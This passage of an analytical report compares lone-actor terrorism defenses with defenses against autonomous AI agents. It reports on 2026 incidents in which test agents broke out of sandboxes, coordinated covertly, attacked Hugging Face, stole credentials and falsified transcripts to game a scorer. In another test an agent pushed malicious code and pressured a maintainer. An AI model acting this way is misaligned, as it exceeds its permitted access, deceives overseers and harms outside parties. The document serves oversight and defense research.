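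Refusing a sale blocks the purchase immediately, whoever the buyer is, so it is hardening in the strict sense. Reporting a purchase helps only if somebody follows up, and Norway's security service did not do so after it learned of one of Anders Behring Breivik's purchases. Reporting is therefore partly a way of finding attackers, and these reports have the same weaknesses as other tips.

The CLAT data help show which chokepoints matter most. Firearms caused 89 percent of the deaths that Ellis and colleagues recorded, and explosives only 4 percent. For each kind of plot, the expected number of deaths per plot is roughly the share of plots that led to an attack multiplied by the average number of deaths per attack.

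| Weapon | Plots that led to an attack | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 100% | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| Explosives | 45% | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Bladed weapons | 92% | 0.36 | 0.33 |

On these figures, a control that led a would-be gunman to use a knife would cut expected deaths by about 95 percent, while one that led a would-be bomber to use a gun would multiply them by about 25. Restricting chemicals could therefore increase deaths in a country where guns are easy to buy, unless the bomber gave up or chose a knife.

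The estimate exaggerates the gap. People who choose guns may be more determined or more capable than people who choose knives, so they might kill more people with any weapon. Breivik's shootings also raise the average for firearms, although it would still be about four without them. The data end in 2014, so they omit the truck attack in Nice, which killed more than 80 people. An attacker who cannot get a gun may rent a truck instead, and would not necessarily kill fewer people.

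It is also unclear how much ingredient controls contributed to the failure of so many bomb plots. Some plotters could not get the chemicals or came to official attention while trying, but others could not make a working bomb. A good test would compare plots before and after each country restricted sales, but CLAT contains only about 20 perpetrators who relied on explosives alone, spread over 15 years and many countries, which is too few for this comparison.

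The evidence on guns is somewhat better. In the period CLAT covers, lone-actor plots in Great Britain killed two people, neither of them with a firearm. In France, four firearm attacks killed 19 people, or 95 percent of those killed in lone-actor attacks there. All five lone-actor attacks in Germany involved firearms. France and Germany had between four and five times as many legally held guns per person as the United Kingdom. Ellis and colleagues conclude that firearm attacks are more likely where more people legally own guns. This is plausible, but with so few countries compared, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

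In 2025, nearly all jihadist attackers in the EU used knives, and Europe's gun laws may well be one reason they killed so few people.

Many lone attackers get their guns legally. Two-thirds of the attackers in the FBI study used firearms, and 69 percent of those had bought a gun legally. Nineteen percent had bought one illegally, 15 percent had borrowed one and 12 percent had stolen one, with some getting guns in more than one way. In the European data, 38 percent of the guns were legally owned. Stricter licensing might help, but these figures do not show how many of the legal buyers it would have refused. Brenton Tarrant got his license after a check that the Royal Commission criticized, and a better check might have revealed how little his referees knew him.

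In the FBI's data, 70 percent of the attackers had been arrested at least once as adults, so refusing guns to everyone who has ever been arrested would have stopped many of these purchases. It would also penalize a very large number of harmless people, including some whom the police had arrested by mistake. Refusing guns only to people convicted of violence would be fairer but would stop fewer attackers.

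Vehicle rental is a much weaker chokepoint. Almost everyone who rents a truck wants to move furniture or goods, and a clerk has no way to recognize someone planning an attack. A check against a police list might have stopped Ballout from renting his van in Berlin, because the police already considered him dangerous, but it would not stop a driver whom nobody suspects.

### Limiting the harm

The Home Office points out that bystanders and staff are usually the first people able to help once an attack begins. They can lead people out, lock the doors, warn others or treat the wounded. Severe bleeding can kill within minutes, so someone nearby with a tourniquet may be more useful than an ambulance that arrives later.

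Suppose a gunman shoots two people a minute until the police stop him. He shoots 20 people if they take ten minutes and eight if they take four. Now suppose the police take ten minutes, but staff lock the inner doors after two, leaving so few people within reach that he can shoot only one every two minutes. He shoots four people before the doors are locked and four afterward. In this example, locking the doors prevents as many shootings as getting police there six minutes sooner, and it is likely to be much cheaper.

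The numbers are invented, and real evidence of this kind is scarce. The fast police response in Auckland probably helped Ahamed Samsudeen's victims survive, but few attackers are being followed by a surveillance team when they strike, and most lone-actor knife attacks kill nobody anyway.

The Home Office considered the 2017 attacks at Manchester Arena, where 22 people died, and at London Bridge and Borough Market, where eight died. It said it could not estimate how many deaths or injuries better preparation would have prevented, so the government has no figure for the main benefit of its policy. Running exercises to measure how quickly staff clear a building or reach a casualty could provide part of that figure.

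### Where attackers go instead

Protecting a target may lead an attacker to choose another place or weapon, which researchers call displacement or substitution. The best-known study, Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), used quarterly counts of several kinds of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. The method predicts each count from recent values of all the counts, then tests whether the level shifts when a new policy begins. It can therefore detect a rise in one kind of attack that coincides with a fall in another.

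One study found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but that kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. An earlier study by William Landes had looked only at hijackings and found far fewer of them after 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, Enders found that other kinds of attack had replaced the missing hijackings one for one.

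The later meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. Other attacks rose by about 6.8 per unit of time, slightly more than hijackings fell, according to CrimeSolutions. The combined change was not statistically significant.

These studies counted attacks and not the harm they did, so they don't show that metal detectors achieved nothing. A hijacker can endanger everyone on an airliner, while an assassin usually has one target, so the number of people in danger could fall even if assassinations replaced hijackings one for one.

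Counting attacks can also make protection look more effective than it is. According to the National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but caused more casualties.

Whether hardening saves lives overall depends on how many attackers move to other targets and how many people they kill there. Suppose that attacks on a site would have killed *h* people on average without hardening, that a share *d* of the attackers go elsewhere, and that attacks there kill *g* people on average. Total deaths fall when *d* × *g* is less than *h*. The table shows the results for ten attackers who would each have killed 20 people in an arena, or 200 in all, assuming that those who do not move give up.

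| What the attackers do after the arena adds searches | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Eight attack people on the street, killing five each | 40 |
| All ten attack a similar arena without searches, killing 20 each | 200 |
| Eight attack the crowd waiting for the search, killing 30 each | 240 |

The last row describes a real danger, because a search creates a line of people packed together on the unprotected side. The Manchester bomber in 2017 struck outside the concert venue. Venues can reduce the problem by opening more entrances or moving people through faster, but adding bag searches alone could make it worse.

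According to the Home Office, British police and the security service regard some displacement as a benefit because it can push attackers toward less crowded places. This reasoning makes sense for a stadium or a famous landmark, but less so for a synagogue with two equally crowded, unguarded synagogues nearby. Most attackers in the FBI study chose targets central to their ideology, so protecting every target of one kind is likely to achieve more than protecting only the most prominent one.

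The airport studies don't show how lone actors behave, because groups carry out most hostage-takings and kidnappings. A lone attacker has fewer ways to replace a complicated attack, but he can still get a knife and find a crowd. In their assessment of domestic terrorism, the FBI and DHS say lone offenders look for soft targets and easily accessible weapons. Some of these attackers may have been avoiding security, while others may never have considered a protected target.

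### The British premises law

After the Manchester Arena bombing, the public inquiry recommended a legal duty to protect the public from terrorism. Parliament passed the *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025*, commonly called Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed. It covers buildings such as shops, theaters, hotels, schools and places of worship, and sorts them by how many people, including staff, can reasonably be expected to be there at once.

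| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| People present at once | 200 to 799 | 800 or more |
| Procedures for evacuation, moving people to safety, lockdown and warnings | Yes | Yes |
| Measures for monitoring, movement, physical security and sensitive information | No | Yes |
| Written plan for the regulator | No | Yes |

Events for 800 or more people have the same duties as enhanced-tier buildings if the organizers check tickets, payment or membership at the entrance. The regulator, the Security Industry Authority, will be able to order a venue to comply, restrict the use of a large venue or stop an event.

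Jonathan Hall, the UK government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, criticized an early draft for confusing two aims. He told a parliamentary committee that the public might expect the law to prevent attacks, but it was really about dealing with the aftermath. His *IRTL Note on draft Terrorism Protection of Premises Bill* (2023) warns that a law meant to prevent attacks would mean bag searches, security arches and extra guards, and that having these at so many sites would profoundly affect British society. The final Act separates the aims better. Smaller venues only have to plan how to limit harm, while larger ones must also make themselves less vulnerable.

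According to ProtectUK (2026), the government's guidance service, the Act exempts open parks without entry checks. A public street is not a qualifying building either, so an equivalent American law would not have required anyone to put a barrier across Bourbon Street. It might have helped people who ran into a large bar, because the Act also requires staff to have procedures for an attack in the immediate vicinity.

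According to Mondaq's *Martyn's Law* (2026), the official guidance states that a venue's duties also do not depend on how likely an attack there is, although venues can weigh the cost and difficulty of each step. A famous London theater and a provincial one of the same size therefore start with the same duties. The rule ignores useful information, since some places are more attractive targets. But lone attackers are hard to predict, and counting seats is much easier than estimating the chance of an attack on each of almost 180,000 sites.

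The main duties under Martyn's Law are not yet in force. The government published its guidance on 15 April 2026, and rules for deciding who is responsible for a building with several uses took effect on 15 October, according to the National Law Review's *Martyn's Law Update* (2026). In November, Travers Smith's *Martyn's Law* (2026) still gave spring 2027 as the expected start. The regulator planned a second round of trial inspections for autumn 2026.

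### Whether protection is worth its cost

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have argued for years that governments should judge security spending as they judge other public safety spending. Their formula, as Nieman Watchdog gives it, is:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

A security measure is worth buying if its benefit exceeds its cost. Mueller and Stewart calculated that officials would have to thwart four major attacks a day to justify American homeland security spending, Privacy SOS reports. That figure depends heavily on what counts as major, since one attack on the scale of September 11 would outweigh many car bombs. Their *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* also counts costs that governments tend to leave out, including 2,300 lives lost by the end of 2003 because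 of fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening.

The British law makes a good test because the Home Office published its estimates. Over ten years, it expected the law to cost £1.83 billion and prevent about £20 million worth of ordinary crime. To justify the remaining cost, the protection against terrorism would have to be worth about £181 million a year. The table assumes that the law reduces the losses from an attack by 30 percent, and it varies the expected number of serious attacks a year at the sites the law covers. One column assumes that each attack costs £200 million, and the other assumes £1 billion to allow for widespread fear and lost business.

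| Serious attacks a year | Annual benefit at £200 million each | Annual benefit at £1 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £6 million | £30 million |
| 0.5 | £30 million | £150 million |
| 1 | £60 million | £300 million |
| 3 | £180 million | £900 million |

The law pays for itself only if, without it, there would be about three serious attacks a year costing £200 million each, or about three every five years costing £1 billion each.

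British experience falls well short of the higher threshold. Seven of the 15 attacks between 2017 and the 2024 assessment, or roughly one a year, targeted venues that the law might cover, and most attacks in those years killed few people or none. Even the £200 million figure is high, because the Home Office put the direct cost of all five attacks in 2017 at £196 million. It also calculated that preventing all 99 deaths from terrorism between 2005 and July 2023 would have been worth about £300 million, a sixth of what the law will cost over ten years.

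The case for the law therefore rests on benefits that are hard to price. The Home Office's figure of £3 million per death is a minimum and leaves out the grief of relatives and the trauma of survivors. Many people would also pay something to feel safer in a crowd. The expected cost is about £5,200 a year for a larger venue and about £330 for a smaller one. The smaller sum is a modest price for staff who know how to lock the doors and get people out.

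The Home Office's own argument is weaker. It called the law value for money partly because doing nothing would meet none of the government's objectives, but almost any new security rule would pass that test. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2023), an official watchdog, reviewed an earlier draft that covered venues for as few as 100 people and found no evidence that the plan would reduce terrorism at small venues. It later gave the revised bill's assessment a green rating, which reflects the quality of the analysis, not whether the law will work.

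In *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill*, Hanson (2025), the minister responsible, promised a review of whether the law meets its objectives, and the Home Office scheduled it for April 2030. Comparing venues just below the 200-person threshold with those just above it will almost certainly not show a difference in deaths, because the whole country had only 24 attacks in over 18 years. The reviewers can find out whether staff have learned the procedures and can carry them out quickly, so they should start timing drills before the duties begin.

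## What an autonomous AI agent would need and what traces it would leave

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A self-sufficient AI agent could pursue a goal and keep itself running without help from people or other agents. It would have no accomplices for investigators to trace, but it would need computers, electricity and accounts. Nearly all of these belong to somebody who might notice the agent using them.

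METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, described this threat in 2024 as "rogue replication," in which agents copy themselves to new machines outside human control. Researchers have since measured many of the skills this would require. In July 2026, agents in two separate tests acted against real organizations without being told to, which gives some evidence of what traces such agents leave and who sees them.

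### Five things an agent has to have

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of most commercial models keep the weights on servers they control, where security staff can log who copies them. A large model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

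*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that the covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect because of its size and the computing power it needs, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Detection may be harder than the paper suggests, since large data centers move terabytes all the time and somebody has to check where the data goes. The argument also fails for small models. Qwen3-0.6B, which the paper uses in an experiment, would take up about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, no more than a downloaded film. But a model that small is far less capable than the ones in the July incidents.

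An agent also needs computing power, which it could rent, steal or get from a willing person. A cloud company knows which account rents each machine, who pays and how heavily the customer uses it. The owner of a hacked computer may notice that it is slower or that the bill is higher.

Renting a machine continuously at $20 an hour costs about $14,600 a month, so an agent that charged customers $50 a job would have to collect 292 payments every month. Banks, payment companies and customers would have records of those payments. Unlike Brenton Tarrant, who could fund his own preparations, an agent that started with no money would have to keep earning it to pay the rent.

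Credentials are the passwords, keys and accounts that let an agent use other people's services. A service can log each use, and an account's rightful owner may notice a login they did not make. Banks and many cloud companies also check a new customer's identity.

Finally, the agent has to keep running when a machine crashes or a company closes its account. If it has a 10 percent chance of being shut down each month, it has a 28 percent chance of surviving a year. With ten copies that faced this risk independently, the chance that at least one survived the year would be 96 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the copies would tend to use the same suppliers and make the same mistakes. Copies that stayed in touch would also create links for investigators to follow.

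| Requirement | Who could observe it on the developer's servers | Who could observe it on other hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's security staff | The developer, if someone steals them; almost nobody, if the developer has published them |
| Computing power | The developer, which supplies it | Cloud companies, or the owner of a hacked computer |
| Money | Nobody, because the developer pays | Banks, payment companies, customers and fraud victims |
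| Credentials | The developer, and any outside service the agent logs in to | The services that issued them and their rightful owners |
| Continued operation | The developer, which can end the run | Hosting companies, and anyone who restores or renews an account |

### On a developer's servers and elsewhere

An agent running on its developer's servers depends on one company for its weights, computing power and maintenance, and that company can switch it off. The company can also record every command and, with many models, read the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Police almost never have comparable records on a human plotter.

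All of that disappears when a model runs on hardware that no developer controls. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had a good reason to use such hardware in July 2026, when it was investigating an attack on its own systems. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

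Someone with worse intentions could do the same. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, points out that a developer cannot fix a weakness in copies it does not host.

An agent running on a willing person's computer would depend on that person to provide the machine and pay for the electricity. It would therefore need almost none of the skills required to support itself, and its host would be unlikely to report an agent he had started himself. Outsiders could still notice what it did to them. In the near future, an agent seems more likely to run unobserved this way than by escaping from a developer and earning money to pay for its own computing.

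### What replication tests have measured

In April 2025, AISI's *RepliBench* divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining model weights, setting up a copy on a new computer, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping the copy running beyond human control. The researchers gave seven leading models 20 groups of tasks, using simulated payment and cloud companies where they could. The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions.

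Those scores count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, so an agent that succeeds on only 7 percent of attempts will pass about half the time. This is a sensible way to look for early signs of an ability, but in the real world the failed attempts might matter more than the successful one, because a bank that catches a forged identity document can close the account and report it.

Every model failed the test's identity check, and the models had trouble setting up copies that would keep working. AISI expected results on the identity check to improve soon because image generators were getting better. Some scores may have been too low because a few models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, while others reported finishing tasks without taking any action.

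AISI designed the test mainly to rule out replication. A model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all may still be unable to combine them. The test therefore becomes less informative as scores rise, and they have risen quickly. AISI reports that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models had exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. Those two models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and maintaining access.

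AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions," where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. When the UK government (2025) announced the findings that December, it also stressed that they came from controlled tests. The need to succeed at every step supports AISI's judgment, but that judgment could quickly go out of date as models improve. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would complete them 66 percent of the time.

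A more recent study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), tested the whole sequence. It requires an agent to break into another computer, copy its weights and the software that operates it, and get the copy running there. As its title indicates, the study concludes that models can do this, so RepliBench's separate tasks are no longer the only evidence. But to be self-sufficient, the copy would also have to either survive after the computer's owner finds it or pay for a machine of its own, and the study requires neither.

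These studies measure whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model would spontaneously try to replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of such attempts. The 2026 study cites earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after reading that they would be replaced. Researchers set up those situations, so the results show that a model may try to copy itself under some conditions, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

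### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, without some of the safeguards its public products have, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Agents still found ways to reach one another and the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board.

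The agents were trying to get passing scores, often on tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The attack was pointless because the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make.

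Other tests suggest that very hard tasks make this behavior more likely. In one of METR's programming tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts once the task was hard enough, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. An agent may therefore break out of a test environment because it keeps trying to complete a very hard task, even if it has no aim of surviving or escaping.

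OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The first note on a message board dates from 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and found that agents had broken the rules by reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity tests and the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

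On 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought down a shared software service. The next day, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. Staff took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had a new message board running. The leaders of the July response did not know about the original board or understand why it mattered, even though other employees had seen it six weeks earlier.

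OpenAI had alerts, but nobody combined them or stopped the tests for long. The Norwegian security service had a similar problem with the report about Anders Behring Breivik's purchase, though OpenAI had much stronger evidence and owned the computers involved.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, based on Hugging Face's timeline, and reports that most of the attackers' 17,600 actions failed. The failed actions also left records. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security data, and it found the break-in through several signals that fit together. It announced on 16 July that it had detected the attack "earlier this week," so detection came within a week of the attack's start.

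Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attackers had done but did not know whose model they were using. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not connect them with the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.

Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, which agents were by then attacking. On 20 July staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI learned of its agents' part 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended. It might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's own systems.

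Even a developer that controls all the hardware needs an accurate list of what is running on it. OpenAI started shutting down the tests at once, but it took longer to find every copy of the main model. By 23 July it had locked the weights and stopped the work it knew of that used that family of models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' chains of thought but was not using it on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible because some agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But the claim comes from OpenAI, which improved its monitoring methods after the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it,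 and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

The transcripts are useful but imperfect evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. It also notes that its data omitted some messages, so its counts are approximate. While an investigator looking into a lone attacker usually has too few records, METR's three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, far more than they could read. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

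### Nineteen actions in a British test

The second incident took place at AISI, which was comparing two simulated computer networks as tests of hacking skill. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took actions on the real internet that went beyond the test, 19 in all.

Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1 of its 35 runs. This difference may mean little, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer.

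AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had arranged for some of the developers' safeguards to be off. None of the agents had escaped. AISI had also misconfigured some of the runs, which gave the agents reason to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. It says it does not yet know how far the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning.

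The maintainer recognized that the code was malicious and refused it. AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This attempt to hide drew attention because a test system had no ordinary reason to use such a network. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour.

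The agents' unauthorized activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days before AISI noticed it. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself as it ran. AISI is now adding one.

| Who noticed | What they noticed | How late | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research staff, late May | An agent using the message board and the internet | About two weeks after the first note | Did not alert the leaders who later handled the July response |
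| OpenAI security staff, 27 June | Suspicious activity on the research network | One day after agents gained administrator control | Let the run continue |
| OpenAI security staff, 5 July | A failed service that agents had taken over | Nine days after agents gained administrator control | Repaired the service and resumed testing |
| Hugging Face, by 16 July | Related signals in its security data | Within a week of the attack's start | Removed the attackers and replaced credentials |
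| OpenAI security staff, 19 and 20 July | Unusual account activity, then stolen credentials | 11 days after the attack's start | Stopped the tests and locked the weights |
| AISI security staff, 28 July | Data leaving a test system | Up to three days | Stopped every run within an hour |

Every discovery in the table came from someone who ran or owned the computers involved. The maintainer who refused the code was more like a bystander, and the members of the public the agent dealt with had no obvious way to know that AISI was responsible for it. An outsider who suspects an AI agent may have no idea whose it is, whereas they could report a suspected human attacker to the police.

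These are also incidents that people eventually discovered and chose to publish. Nobody can calculate from them how often agents do such things unnoticed.

### Was any of these agents self-sufficient?

The agents at OpenAI could not keep themselves running once the company's test ended. They came closest to independence in obtaining credentials, finding login details that people had carelessly left on the public internet and using them to get more. They also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the models producing those commands depended on OpenAI's weights and computers, and OpenAI paid for everything. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, although it did not know why so many stopped at once.

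The agents also depended on one another. METR found that by working together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. The incident is therefore good evidence of what a large group of agents can do, but much weaker evidence of what one could do alone.

The agents in the AISI test were no more self-sufficient. They could open accounts and contact strangers, but AISI had given them internet access and could end their runs at any time.

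However, later agents can use what an earlier one leaves behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator control. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ending a run is therefore not enough if the agent's accounts and files are still available to the next one. Investigators need to preserve copies as evidence before removing them.

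OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If someone ran similar agents on their own hardware, Hugging Face could still detect the break-in and collect its log of more than 17,000 events. But no developer would have matching transcripts, and nobody at OpenAI could turn the agents off.

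## Which counterterrorism defenses would carry over to an autonomous AI agent

The trouble that intelligence services have with lone actors suggests an argument about AI agents:

1. Some defenses work by intercepting coordination among attackers.
2. A self-sufficient AI agent does not need to coordinate with anyone.
3. Those defenses would therefore miss it.

The first premise is true of network mapping, which needs links to follow. But a gun dealer can refuse a sale, a mother can call the police, and a bollard can stop a van without anyone intercepting a message. So even if the second premise is right, the argument shows only that one kind of defense would fail.

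The second premise is harder to judge, because none of the agents in the July 2026 incidents supported itself. The best evidence comes from the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Do agents need one another?

OpenAI had meant those agents to work separately, but METR reports that they quickly organized. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents recruited those with little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks.

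The agents made progress by working together, which counts against the second premise, at least for hard tasks. An agent that avoided all contact would have given up useful help, as a lone plotter does.

The evidence may not apply to agents in general, though. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the main model partly to collaborate with other agents, so its agents may have been unusually quick to team up. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination was helpful rather than distracting. A more capable agent might need less help, just as a gunman needs less help than a bomb-maker. The second premise is therefore a guess about future agents, and the data on current ones are mostly evidence against it.

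### Copies instead of accomplices

An agent that needs help may not have to recruit anybody, because it could start more copies of itself. Its limit is the number of computers it can get and keep, rather than one person's hours and skills. The record of human lone actors therefore gives little reassurance about such an agent. This is an inference from how software works, since nobody has reported an agent copying itself on a large scale outside human control.

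Copies of one model might also act together without exchanging messages. Louis Beam's leaderless resistance relied on followers who read the same propaganda and chose similar targets on their own. The copies have much more in common than those followers did, because they have the same weights.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested how well models coordinate without communicating. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Random choices match 1 percent of the time, but people do better because they pick numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

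The researchers gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and ran each question 90 times. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where some answers depended on subtle cultural knowledge. Models from the same family agreed more often than models from a mix of families. More reasoning did not improve agreement and sometimes reduced it.

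If a copy chooses option *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, two copies make the same choice with probability Σ*p*ⱼ². Suppose there are ten targets, and each copy picks the same one 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. Two copies will then choose the same target about 64 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if all ten were equally likely.

But these were games about picking the same answer, and a complicated attack requires participants to do different things. If ten copies each pick one of ten jobs at random, they will leave an average of 3.5 jobs undone. If they all think alike, they may all pick the same job. The coordinator on the message board complained of "too many duplicate efforts" even though its agents could talk. An agent could reduce the problem by planning before it copied itself and assigning each copy a part, but the copies would still need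 messages when the plan went wrong. Silent copies therefore seem better suited to many similar attacks than to one elaborate attack.

Similarity also helps investigators. They can rerun an agent's incident with one fact changed, which they cannot do for a human attacker such as Anders Behring Breivik. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents offline and builds a matched version of each that lacks only the suspected cause. ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of 108 replications. Agents built on five current models repeated the original mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, and rarely caused harm when the suspected cause was missing.

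### Speed, deterrence and motive

Agents can act faster than officials can decide what to do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised that its monitoring would alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop. In that time, 100 agents each taking one action every ten seconds would take 18,000 actions, slightly more than in the entire attack. An alert to a person is therefore too slow unless an automatic circuit breaker has already stopped the run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and compares them to the automatic halts on stock exchanges.

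Threats of punishment may not work either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary who weighs consequences and changes course, which an uncontrolled AI may not do. Gruetzemacher thinks strong defenses could still deter an AI system by making it less confident that a takeover would succeed. Both could be right, because an agent could ignore punishment and still respond to poor odds. But the Hugging Face agents are a discouraging example, because they kept trying even when most of their actions failed.

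Their motive also differed from a terrorist's, since they were trying to pass a test rather than to affect an audience. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" can mislead, because the documented behavior looks like agents persistently pursuing narrow objectives with powerful tools and weak safeguards. If so, developers can change the objective or the tools, which police cannot do with a suspect.

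*Replication of Agentic Security Events* supports this view. Most of the incidents with real-world harm had no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models. Such a warning would be useless against a committed terrorist, and perhaps also against an agent that had adopted a harmful goal.

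### Six defenses and their counterparts

The comparison with terrorism is most useful one defense at a time, because the evidence differs so much between defenses.

| Defense against agents | Counterpart for lone actors | What somebody has to observe | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting agents' messages | Network mapping | The channel the agents use | Data from one large incident |
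| Cloud customer checks | Controls on guns and chemicals | Who is renting computers, and for whom | Mostly analogy with banking |
| Agent identifiers | License plates | A tag, or the records of the model's vendor | Proposals and early tests |
| Monitoring behavior and reasoning | Leakage and threat assessment | Logs of what agents do and write | Incident data |
| Incident reporting | Tips from bystanders | Harm or odd behavior, seen from outside | Replications of reported incidents |
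| Hardening | Barriers and locked doors | Nothing about the attacker's identity | One documented break-in, otherwise analogy |

### Intercepting messages

Investigators need to know where to find the agents' messages. The Hugging Face agents left theirs in the storage of a service for distributing software packages, an unusual place to look for conversations. Once investigators had the main board, they learned far more from it than the NSA learned from call records, because they could read what the agents wrote and see which agents gave work to others.

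Removing the leading coordinator might not have stopped the attack. METR estimates that this coordinator's share of all assignments fell from about 20 percent to about 5 percent as others took over. The attack faded after every central coordinator METR had identified stopped running, but many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the attack had found little of use.

Interception also requires a rule about which messages are acceptable. OpenAI lets models delegate work and talk to one another in some of its training, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. If agents routinely exchange messages as part of their work, the fact that two agents were in contact will reveal as little as the fact that two people spoke by phone.

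Isolation avoids this difficulty by blocking the messages, so nobody has to interpret them. OpenAI has said it will restrict network access in its tests and isolate risky projects. But agents that need shared services may find new ways to communicate through them, and isolation does not stop copies that can act without messages.

### Checking who rents the computers

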